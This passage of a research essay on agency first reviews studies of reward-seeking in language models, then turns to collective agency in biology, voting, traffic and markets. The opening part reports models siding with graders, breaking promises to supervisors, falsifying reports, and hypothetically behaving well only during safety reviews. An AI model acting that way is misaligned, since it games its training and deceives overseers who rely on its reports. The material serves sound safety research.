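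Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party likes and never how AI models respond. If *R* is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

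logit *R*(grader prefers double) − logit *R*(grader prefers single),

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The design needs the parties to have opposed preferences because, when the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party, the models tended to assume that the others agreed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model may take that for a test.

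The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse that.

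Højmark and colleagues then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Their preferences among the other three changed much less, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to everything they read. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others.

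Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. This table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

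The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Its honesty in that condition therefore seems to depend on being rewarded, and might disappear if the model believed that nobody was checking. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

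In these results, the late version comes close to meeting Kenton's definition of an agent, because it acts differently when it believes its actions will have different effects. It sometimes writes down the grader's likely verdict before choosing an action, which is foresight in this report's sense. But the evidence comes mostly from coding tasks, and the measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

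Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The effect did not replicate. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

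### Why some training favours it

One hypothesis is that varied training tasks favor reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Such a trick gains only when its task comes up, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can gain on every task. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, each of which adds 0.01 to the log-weight of whatever helped. Reward-seeking gains 10 in total. If it starts out 1,000 times rarer than the tricks, its log-weight starts ln 1,000 = 6.9 below theirs, so it ends 3.1 above where they started.

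| Kinds of task | Gain for each local trick | Reward-seeking, after its handicap | Which ends up ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.1 | The local tricks |
| 10 | 1 | 3.1 | Reward-seeking |

The amount of training is the same in both rows. The example favours reward-seeking because it leaves out the Beam rule, under which rare behaviours gain slowly at first. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a fuller toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare.

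*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) turns such arguments into a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes numerically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several training pipelines. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments.

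That prediction covers every general strategy, and most of these, such as arithmetic and careful reading, are welcome. Variety would produce reward-seeking in particular only if thinking about the grader earned reward that competence at the tasks didn't, as it would if the grader made exploitable mistakes. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests sided with the grader far more than the original did. The average shift in its behaviour on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

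Our ancestors could not aim at genetic fitness because they didn't know it existed, but a language model has learned about graders and training from text. Selection can therefore produce a reward-seeking agent, one that pursues the quantity used to select it. Such an agent is aligned with the training process but misaligned with the people who designed that process as a proxy for what they wanted. The danger is then that an agent able to plan will over-optimize the proxy.

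Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several things such a model might pursue. For example, it might instead aim to be the version its developers keep and release. That model would do what the grader rewards when scores decide which version is kept, but would behave perfectly when a safety review decides. A test in which the grader rewards something users don't want could miss it, so researchers would also need to vary what the model believes about how developers choose between versions.

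## Checking whether a group behaves as one agent

Researchers could know the goal of every AI model in a group and still not know how the group behaves. Capable members can interfere with each other, and members with modest goals can together pursue a goal that none of them has. A *collective agent* is a group whose joint behaviour we can predict well by treating it as one agent with one goal. The argument from instrumental convergence could apply to a collective agent even when it applies to none of its members.

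### Treating products and processes as agents

Biologists often describe living things as if they had goals. Samir Okasha calls this *agential thinking* and distinguishes two kinds. One treats a product of evolution as an agent, as when someone says that a cactus grows spines to stop animals from eating it. The other treats selection as an agent, as when someone says that nature chose the best design for a desert plant. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts the first kind when the product has what he calls *unity of purpose*. He thinks the second kind often goes too far and causes confusion.

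His reasons for rejecting the second kind are close to Birch's. No theory guarantees that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to find out from evidence how well adapted each organism is. Even a superb design isn't evidence that the process behind it had a goal.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) says a person has unity of purpose if their goals mostly fit together and their actions mostly further those goals. If either condition fails badly enough, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do. An organism has unity of purpose if its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. A single trait, such as the heart, can have a function, but only a whole organism can have a goal, and only if the functions of its traits don't work against each other.

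Unity of purpose doesn't require thought. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay, and Okasha sees no harm in saying they want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. He adds that a bee doesn't really want anything and is only obeying her hormones. Saying that the workers want this describes what their behaviour is for, so it isn't evidence of foresight.

Okasha gives three examples in which unity partly breaks down. In some male fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y chromosome. The male produces far fewer sperm, but the genes spread because the surviving sperm carry them. An ant infected with a parasitic liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. The third example is a hypothetical gene that makes a mother mouse kill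 any of her pups that lack it. In each case, a biologist who assumed that everything the animal does serves its own reproduction would misunderstand what it was doing.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. If a single trait that evolved for another reason were enough to destroy it, hardly any organism would count as an agent, because selfish genes are common. If some disunity is acceptable, biologists can no longer use the condition to decide when to stop treating an organism as an agent. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) stop the plant from producing pollen. Okasha says this male sterility is the goal of those genes rather than of the plant. Wilson replies that one could just as well say the plant tolerates it and remains an agent, as people do despite conflicting desires.

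Gardner (2019) makes a more basic criticism in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. He thinks Okasha asks how well the idea of agency describes organisms, when scientists should ask whether it helps them make testable predictions. Biologists who model rabbit populations allow fractions of a rabbit because the mathematics works better that way, and Gardner thinks they can treat organisms as agents for the same reason.

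Okasha and Gardner disagree about whether a group of genetically identical animals can have adaptations of its own. Okasha holds that if a herd is fast only because each deer in it is fast, speed is an adaptation of the deer and not of the herd, even if the deer are clones. Gardner replies that what is best for a clone is also best for its group, so both descriptions lead to the same predictions and are equally valid. In the same way, one can describe a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium as pursuing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection.

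Gardner's standard suits threat arguments better, because two descriptions that predict the same behaviour also predict the same danger. But Okasha's condition helps explain why such predictions will fail when the parts work against each other. Okasha and Gardner also largely agree about which groups qualify as single agents. Okasha accepts only groups that resemble a single organism, and Gardner accepts only those with little or no selection among their members.

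### When a group of organisms qualifies

Gardner had already worked out that condition with Alan Grafen in 2009. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, start from a version of the Price equation that separates selection between groups from selection within them. For organisms that copy themselves, living in groups of equal size, the change in the share of cooperators is

Δp̄ = [Cov(*W*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + E(Cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ))]/w̄.

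Here *W*ᵢ is the average number of offspring per member of group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the group's share of cooperators. The first covariance compares whole groups. The second compares the members *j* within one group, and E averages the result over all groups.

Suppose there are two groups of four. As in the earlier example, a cooperator has 1 + 3*x* offspring and a defector has 2 + 3*x*, but *x* is now the share of cooperators in their own group. Three members of the first group and one member of the second cooperate, so half the population cooperates. The first group averages 3.5 offspring per member and the second 2.5. The table shows the results for these groups and for two variations.

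| Groups | Effect of selection between groups | Effect of selection within groups | Cooperators one generation later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed, members compete | +4.2 points | −6.3 points | 47.9% |
| Mixed, members share offspring equally | +4.2 points | 0 | 54.2% |
| Clones, one group all cooperators and the other all defectors | +16.7 points | 0 | 66.7% |

In the first row, the more cooperative group does better, but cooperation still declines because defectors do better than cooperators inside each group. Someone who treated each group as an agent maximizing its own reproduction would predict the wrong direction of change in this row and the right direction in the other two.

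Gardner and Grafen test six links between selection and optimization, which subdivide the links Grafen had proved for individuals. All six hold for clonal groups. Four hold if the members differ genetically but something keeps their expected success equal, and none hold if members can compete freely. Selection between groups is also present in this last case, so Gardner and Grafen reject the common view that a group becomes an adapted unit whenever selection between groups is strong.

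The two links that fail for groups with suppressed competition concern improvement. Suppose a group would do better with one digger and three guards, but every existing group consists of four identical generalists. A rare digger would probably be among three generalists and might do no good there. The population could then stay in a state worse than the best available, even though no member gains at another's expense. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, suggest that the links might hold if the whole improved group arrived at once, for example by migrating from elsewhere.

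### Conflicts inside bodies and colonies

Animal bodies satisfy the first condition well because each one grows from a single cell. Its cells start out as clones, so a skin cell that never reproduces still helps pass on its own genes when the body has offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that the first multicellular organisms therefore had no conflict between their cells, which divided too few times for harmful mutations to matter.

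Larger bodies need more cell divisions, and each division can introduce a mutation. Cancer cells that multiply faster than their neighbours spread by selection within the body. Conflict between genes is older. Some genes get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, and others copy themselves around the genome. Mitochondria have their own genes, which can spread at the expense of the rest. Organisms limit this conflict by inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, so different lineages rarely meet in the same cell. Such controls usually work well enough for us to treat a body as one agent, except when a doctor is treating a tumour.

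Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, in which members would gain from different outcomes, from actual conflict, in which they act on the difference. A honeybee queen mates with several males, so her daughters include both full and half-sisters. A worker would gain by raising her full sisters as the new queens, but workers can't reliably tell full sisters from half-sisters, so the conflict remains potential. If they could, the colony might become less united without any change in its members' interests.

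Bees also conflict over who produces sons. Males develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can lay male eggs without mating. The standard relatedness calculation shows what each worker stands to gain.

| Mother of the male | A worker's relatedness to him |
|---|---:|
| The worker herself | 0.50 |
| The queen | 0.25 |
| Another worker, if the queen mated once | 0.375 |
| Another worker, on average, if the queen mated with ten males | 0.15 |

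If a honeybee queen has mated with ten males, each worker gains most by laying eggs herself, but she also gains by eating other workers' eggs and sparing the queen's. This *worker policing* suppresses nearly all competition within colonies without requiring any worker to serve the colony's interests. Gardner and Grafen therefore say that policing causes group adaptation but isn't an example of it. A group can become more like a single agent because its members restrain each other for their own benefit.

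Twyman and Gardner extend the theory to colonies with one queen and completely sterile workers. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes have any influence, the queen must be related to the workers, or selection can't favor genes that improve the colony. Any relatedness above zero is enough. If workers reproduce or a colony has several queens, all six links fail as exact results. Complete reproductive monopolies by one queen are rare, and biologists have described them only in some stingless bees and some ants.

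Sterility doesn't remove every conflict. If the queen has mated once, a worker is three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers, but the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. So workers gain from raising a larger share of females than is best for the queen. Twyman and Gardner's model leaves out differences between the sexes, so it can't show how much this conflict matters. A colony might behave as one agent when it defends its nest and as several when it divides food between male and female young.

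Biologists disagree about how much conflict early colonies had to overcome. According to Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma argues that there was almost none if the founding pair mated for life, because a worker was then as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Bourke agrees that this equality made it easier for helping to evolve, but points out that daughters could still compete to replace a founding queen. Clones avoid this problem because they are equally related to everyone's offspring, which is one reason to ask whether many copies of one AI model resemble a clonal group.

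### Consistent members without a consistent group

A group can fail to behave as one agent even when no member cheats or competes for offspring. In the second section, three AI agents chose a supplier by majority vote. Each agent had a consistent ranking, but their votes formed a cycle. The table shows which rankings produced each result, with ABC meaning that an agent ranks A first and C last.

| Vote | Rankings that favour the winner | Result |
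|---|---|---|
| A against B | ABC and CAB | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | ABC and BCA | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | BCA and CAB | C wins 2–1 |

No ranking of the suppliers fits all three results. If the group ranked A first, it would not choose C over A. Ranking B or C first fails in the same way, because each also lost a vote to another supplier. A model that treats the group as one agent with a fixed ranking can predict at most two of the three votes.

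The outcome also depends on the order of the votes. If the group first chooses between A and B and then compares the winner with C, it ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. Someone who knew the members' rankings could get any result by choosing which supplier to leave out of the first vote. An observer who saw only the final choice might think the group had a goal, when the choice came from whoever set the agenda.

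If three voters each choose one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, such a cycle arises in only 12 of the 216 combinations. Cycles also don't arise when the options lie along one scale and every voter prefers options closer to their favourite. If three people are choosing an office temperature of 18, 20 or 22 degrees, nobody ranks 20 last, because it lies between the other two, and the middle voter's favourite beats each alternative. The group then has a consistent ranking even though its members disagree. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor measure of disunity, and we also have to know how the group turns its members' preferences into decisions.

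### A causal definition of a collective agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a general test that uses only a group's behaviour and doesn't depend on genes or voting. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after someone interferes.

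Jørgensen and colleagues base their definition of an agent on a *rationality relation*, which lists the policies (rules for choosing actions) that an agent with a given goal could adopt in each situation it might face. In the main version, called best response, these are the policies with the highest expected utility given what everyone else is doing. A component counts as an agent with that goal if its actual policy is on the list in every situation. A goal that rates all outcomes equally would put every policy on the list, so they define a *non-trivial* agent as an agent whose policy changes between at least two situations.

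The next step is *abstraction*, which connects a detailed model of the members to a simpler model of the whole group. One translation turns the members' actions into an action of the group, and another turns changes to the members into changes to the group. We can then predict the effect of a change either by making it in the detailed model and translating the outcome, or by translating the change and running the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same answer for every change the translation covers, and also when nothing changes. If the group counts as an agent in a valid simple model, it is a collective agent.

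Agents that share a goal don't necessarily behave as one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are currently choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent if each makes its best response to the other's current choice. If each instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1 and the pair would count as one agent. Even clones with identical interests could have the same difficulty.

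### A goal that neither part has

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its parts has. An *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, can seek reward even though neither part has the real reward as its goal. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the world can end up in a good state, which brings a reward 90 per cent of the time, or a bad one, which brings it 10 per cent of the time. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and action 0 with probability 0.3. An accurate critic predicts

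action 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74;

action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The actor chooses action 1. Swapping the rewards of the two states changes the predictions to 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with a single reward-maximizing agent predicts both choices correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it predicts the actor's choice for all probabilities and rewards in this one-step problem.

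An existing method for finding incentives, applied separately to the actor and the critic in an actor-critic system, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. The system as a whole does have one, because the state determines the reward. Someone who checks only the individual parts could therefore miss a goal of the whole system.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, and it covers changes to the world and its rewards but not tampering with the critic. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.74 and 0.34 before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1, and the one-agent model would be wrong. Anyone who claims that a group is one agent should therefore state which interventions the claim covers.

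Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member's policy stays fixed whatever happens to the rest of the system. For instance, a hundred simple thermostats can't jointly adapt to a change that turns their heaters into coolers if none of them can change its own rule. The proof requires that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. It also requires the simple model to preserve every difference in the information that the group acts on, because otherwise a different mixture of inputs could look like a new policy. The result doesn't rule out collective agency in groups whose members learn, or whose owners retrain them when conditions change.

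### Five countries as five agents

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well an approximate one predicts. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. If *q* is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world total, a citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*².

The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes further pollution less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from global pollution. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The researchers then reduced some citizens' *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how each country's pollution changed.

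In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Its best choice is the level at which a little more pollution would no longer raise its utility:

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to learn how changes to citizens change the ratio *A*/*B* for each country. They tested it on 500 new interventions against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels that occur without an intervention. They tried three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. In median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen's preferences decide.

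| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | One-agent model compared with the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | 9.3% higher |

A country with two citizens shows why the voting systems differ. If global pollution is ignored and the citizens' utilities are 4*q* − *q*² and 8*q* − *q*², one wants a level of 2 and the other a level of 4. Their total utility is 12*q* − 2*q*², which is highest at 3. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, the country behaves exactly like one agent with that utility. Under a random dictator, it chooses 2 or 4, never 3. An observer who knows who the dictator is can again model the country as one agent, but the simple model doesn't include that information.

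The 95 per cent improvement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Adding up utilities of this form always gives another utility of the same form, so the one-agent model was certain to fit Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting if the network learned the translation well. The median result is stronger evidence because it wasn't guaranteed. But each country was choosing a single number, and every citizen preferred levels closer to their own favourite. These conditions prevent majority cycles. The model could fit much worse if the vote covered several unrelated issues.

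The baseline was also easy to beat because it ignored the interventions. A stricter comparison would include a network that predicts pollution directly from the changes to citizens, without treating countries as agents. If that network did as well with the same data, treating countries as agents would have added little to the prediction. The test interventions came from the same range as the training ones, so the results don't show how well the model would predict the effects of changes outside that range.

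Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and suggest applying the method to groups of language-model agents. They note that their models describe equilibria and don't capture groups whose strategies keep cycling as the members learn. For groups like the rock-paper-scissors populations, an observer would need a model of how behaviour changes over time.

### How to run the check

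The biology and the causal definition suggest a three-stage check that starts by measuring internal conflict. For each important decision, the observer should find out what every member would choose alone, whether any member can gain at the group's expense, and what stops it from doing so. If members copy or replace each other, the Price equation gives the strength of selection within the group. The observer should also record potential conflicts, because better information or weaker policing could make them actual.

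The observer should then write down the group's supposed goal, intervene on individual members, and compare the one-agent model's predictions with those of at least two rival models. One should predict that nothing changes, and another that each member pursues its own goal.

To test whether a group behaves as one agent, an intervention should be one to which a single agent and separate agents would respond differently. If one boat breaks down in a cooperative of ten fishing boats that supposedly maximizes their total profit, the other nine may catch more fish. That fits the one-agent model, but competing boats would also catch more, because the broken boat leaves more fish in the sea. A better test is to offer one crew $500 to fish in a breeding ground, which would cost each of the other nine boats $100. The cooperative would lose $400 overall, so the one-agent model predicts that the crew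 will refuse, while the separate-boats model predicts that it will accept. If crews refuse 18 of 20 such offers, the one-agent model is right 90 per cent of the time and the separate-boats model 10 per cent.

A crew might refuse an offer only because it fears that the others would punish it. The group then still behaves as one agent, as a well-policed bee colony does, but perhaps only while its members can watch each other. Repeating some of the offers in secret would show whether the unity depends on policing. A group may also act as one agent in some decisions and not in others, so the observer should test the decisions that would lead to the feared harm.

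## Applying the checks to markets and companies

A fishing cooperative has a stated goal that an observer can test, but nobody sets a goal for a market. The first check for a market is therefore for direction, meaning whether people who each choose for themselves push any definite quantity up or down. For most markets, nobody can name such a quantity. Road traffic, in which drivers compete for space instead of goods, is an exception. Mathematicians can write down exactly what the drivers minimize, even though no driver cares about that quantity.

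### What drivers minimize without meaning to

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, some through town A and the rest through town B. The road from Start to A takes (cars/100) minutes, and the road from A to End always takes 45. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes (cars/100). The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

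Then the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 use the link, each congested road takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80. No driver switches back, because either old route would now take 85. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games*, explains what the drivers are minimizing. In a *potential game*, there is a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. For traffic, the potential is

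Φ = Σ ∫₀ˣ *c*(*y*) d*y*,

where the sum runs over all the roads, *x* is the number of cars on a road, and *c*(*y*) is the time the road takes with *y* cars on it. This is what total travel time would be if the cars joined each road one by one and each suffered only the delay caused by earlier arrivals. A driver who saves ten minutes by switching lowers Φ by ten, whatever the switch does to everyone else.

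A congested road with *x* cars adds *x*²/200 to the potential Φ, and a 45-minute road adds 45*x*. Before the link opens, Φ is 2 × 20,000 + 2 × 90,000 = 220,000. When everyone uses the link, Φ is 2 × 80,000 = 160,000.

| Drivers using the link | Potential | Total travel time (driver-minutes) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 220,000 | 260,000 |
| 500 | 208,125 | 258,750 |
| 1,000 | 197,500 | 260,000 |
| 2,000 | 180,000 | 270,000 |
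| 4,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

The potential falls from each row of the table to the next. Total travel time also falls slightly at first, so a city that measured it after 500 drivers had switched would have called the link a success.

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) proves that when there are very many drivers, the equilibria are exactly the traffic patterns that minimize the potential. If drivers keep switching to faster routes, a disturbance such as a closed lane has no lasting effect once the lane reopens. Such traffic is therefore an optimizer in Flint's sense, but nobody aims to minimize the potential. Drivers want short trips for themselves, and the city wants a low total travel time.

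The two trees that compete for light are also in a potential game. Each tree gains 2 seeds by growing tall, so the potential rises from 0 to 2 to 4, while the total number of seeds falls from 20 to 16 to 12.

It is less clear how often Braess's paradox occurs on real roads. Wolitzky describes the evidence from road closures as mostly anecdotal. In a 2008 simulation, closing Main Street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reduced travel times to Boston, but Wolitzky thinks it is debatable how convincing such simulations are.

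### How much harm the wrong quantity can do

Minimizing the wrong quantity does limited harm if it stays close to the right one. When travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, total travel time is never less than the potential and never more than twice the potential. The total at equilibrium is therefore at most twice the potential there. Since drivers minimize the potential, this is at most twice the potential under the best possible routing, which in turn is at most twice the best possible total. In the example,

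320,000 ≤ 2 × 160,000 ≤ 2 × 208,125 ≤ 2 × 258,750.

Roughgarden also proves a tighter limit of 4/3 on the factor by which selfish routing can be worse than the best routing on such roads. Here the factor is 1.24.

No such limit holds if congestion sets in suddenly. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes *x*¹⁰⁰⁰ hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour driving. Sending 1 per cent of drivers down the first road would cut the average trip to about 36 seconds. The same can happen when people over-optimize a proxy.

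A city can use tolls to change what drivers minimize as a group without giving any driver a new goal. Wolitzky and Roughgarden recommend charging for the delay that a driver causes to others. Under the best routing in Braess's network, 2,250 cars use each congested road, and one more car slows each of them by a hundredth of a minute, so the toll on each road should be worth 22.5 minutes. The route with the link then adds up to 2 × (22.5 + 22.5) = 90 minutes in time and tolls, and each old route to 22.5 + 22.5 + 45 = 90. With 500 drivers on the link, nobody gains by switching, and the average trip takes 64.7 minutes. If the toll varies with traffic, the potential becomes total travel time.

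### Games in which nothing keeps falling

Wolitzky notes that most games have no potential. Rock-paper-scissors can't have one, because a series of improving switches leads back to the start, and a quantity that falls with every switch can't return to its starting value.

Even traffic can lose its potential function when some players are large. In Roughgarden's example, one of two players sends twice as much traffic as the other, and each must use a single route. Whichever routes they are using, one of them can do better by switching, so they never settle. If both sent the same amount, the network would have a resting point. A market of many small traders may therefore have a direction but lose it when a few large companies dominate.

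Better learning rules can't always solve this problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games, no rule for adjusting strategies leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that the proof concerns an unusual game, with three strategies for each of two players, and the strictest definition of convergence, and aims to extend the result to more typical games and looser definitions. Prices can also cycle. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy in which prices follow the textbook rule, rising for scarce goods and falling for plentiful ones, but never reach equilibrium.

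### Whether a market acts like one consumer

Economics does have a famous theorem about where markets settle, the *first welfare theorem*. It applies when every good has a market, everyone is fully informed, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and nobody's actions affect others except through prices. Any equilibrium is then *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. By the *second welfare theorem*, which needs additional conditions on preferences and production, a market can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way.

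Braess's drivers break one of the conditions, because each slows down the others without paying for it. But even a market that meets every condition doesn't necessarily maximize anything. If two hungry people share ten loaves, every division that wastes nothing is efficient, including one that gives all ten to the same person, so efficiency doesn't rank these divisions.

Economists can describe an efficient outcome as the choice of an imaginary planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The weights depend on each person's wealth. If utilities are logarithmic, someone with three times another person's wealth counts three times as much. A shift in wealth therefore changes the planner's goal, so the market has steadiness only while the distribution of wealth stays the same. This makes Davidson's question about who will own the capital in an automated economy especially important.

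Total demand has the same problem. Suppose Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, Bob does the opposite, and both goods cost $1. If Alice has $90 and Bob has $30, together they buy 70 peppers and 50 mushrooms. If Alice has $30 and Bob has $90, they buy 50 peppers and 70 mushrooms. A single consumer with $120 and a firm preference between the two baskets would choose the same one both times.

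In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell, in an economy where every consumer maximizes a utility function. Excess demand must change smoothly with prices and depend only on relative prices, and the total value of what people want to buy must equal the total value of what they want to sell. They proved that it can otherwise take essentially any shape. One reason is that price changes redistribute wealth. When the price of peppers rises, pepper growers get richer and may buy more of everything, including peppers.

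An exception occurs if everyone would spend an extra dollar the same way, because then total demand doesn't depend on who gets the dollar. Rich and poor people usually spend extra money differently, so this condition seldom holds exactly, and total demand can be as inconsistent as a majority vote.

### Free gains that a market passes up

Nate Soares and the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued over whether this matters for AI, and Soares published a stylized version of their conversation in 2023. Wentworth begins with coherence arguments. Nobody can money-pump a well-functioning market, but to have a utility function, the market must also never pass up a guaranteed gain. A trader who refuses both to swap a mushroom for a pepper and to swap a pepper for two mushrooms has passed up a free mushroom.

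According to Wentworth, markets often lack this second property. Suppose one mushroom costs three peppers, and an outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice, who likes peppers, owns nearly everything, she accepts, but if Bob does, he refuses. The market's response therefore depends on who owns the goods, which can't be inferred from the price.

Soares replies that this only means we are looking at the wrong outcomes. A market could have a consistent ranking of *who gets what*, in which a pepper for Alice can have a different value from one for Bob. Wentworth answers with two trades that affect both Alice and Bob.

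| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | Loses 1 pepper | Gains 2 mushrooms |
| Second trade | Gains 3 peppers | Loses 2 mushrooms |
| Both together | Gains 2 peppers | No change |

Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, so they miss two free peppers. No utility function fits these choices. If the market had one, refusing the first trade would mean that the trade's result ranked no higher than the present state. Refusing to follow it with the second trade would mean that the final result ranked no higher than the first trade's result, and so no higher than the present state. But if someone offered the final result directly, Alice would accept and Bob wouldn't object. In the terms of the second section, the market's preferences are incomplete. The vetoes also protect it from money pumps, since no series of trades that everyone accepts can leave them all worse off.

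Wentworth concludes that groups of agents are not generally agents. Soares denies this for agents who are clever enough. He argues that Alice and Bob would accept both trades, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would end up with one more pepper than before. Wentworth objects that this requires a private deal outside the market price. Soares expects traders who value resources to fight for a way to make such deals.

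Soares also thinks they could manage without one. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the market gets an offer that gains Alice $1,000,000 and loses Bob $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average. The agreement works only if the loser keeps to it after the toss, which Soares expects of agents with a better decision theory than the one economists usually assume. He accepts that utilities alone don't determine how to share the gains, so the traders also need a common idea of fairness.

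Wentworth finds this partly persuasive, but replies that a pancreas and a brain region will never make a private deal over the body's energy supply, and that participants in real financial markets coordinate badly. Soares agrees that many present-day optimizers are worse at taking free gains than at avoiding money pumps. They still disagree about whether studying such systems will help with alignment. Wentworth hopes to learn from bacteria and markets, while Soares expects the most capable AI systems to take any free resources available.

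Wentworth seems right about existing markets, and Soares describes what could change if bargaining became easy and promises reliable, as might happen in economies run by AI agents. An observer can test for this change by offering pairs of trades like those in the table. If traders start making side payments and accept both trades in a pair, the market is becoming more like a single agent.

### Whether firms maximize profit

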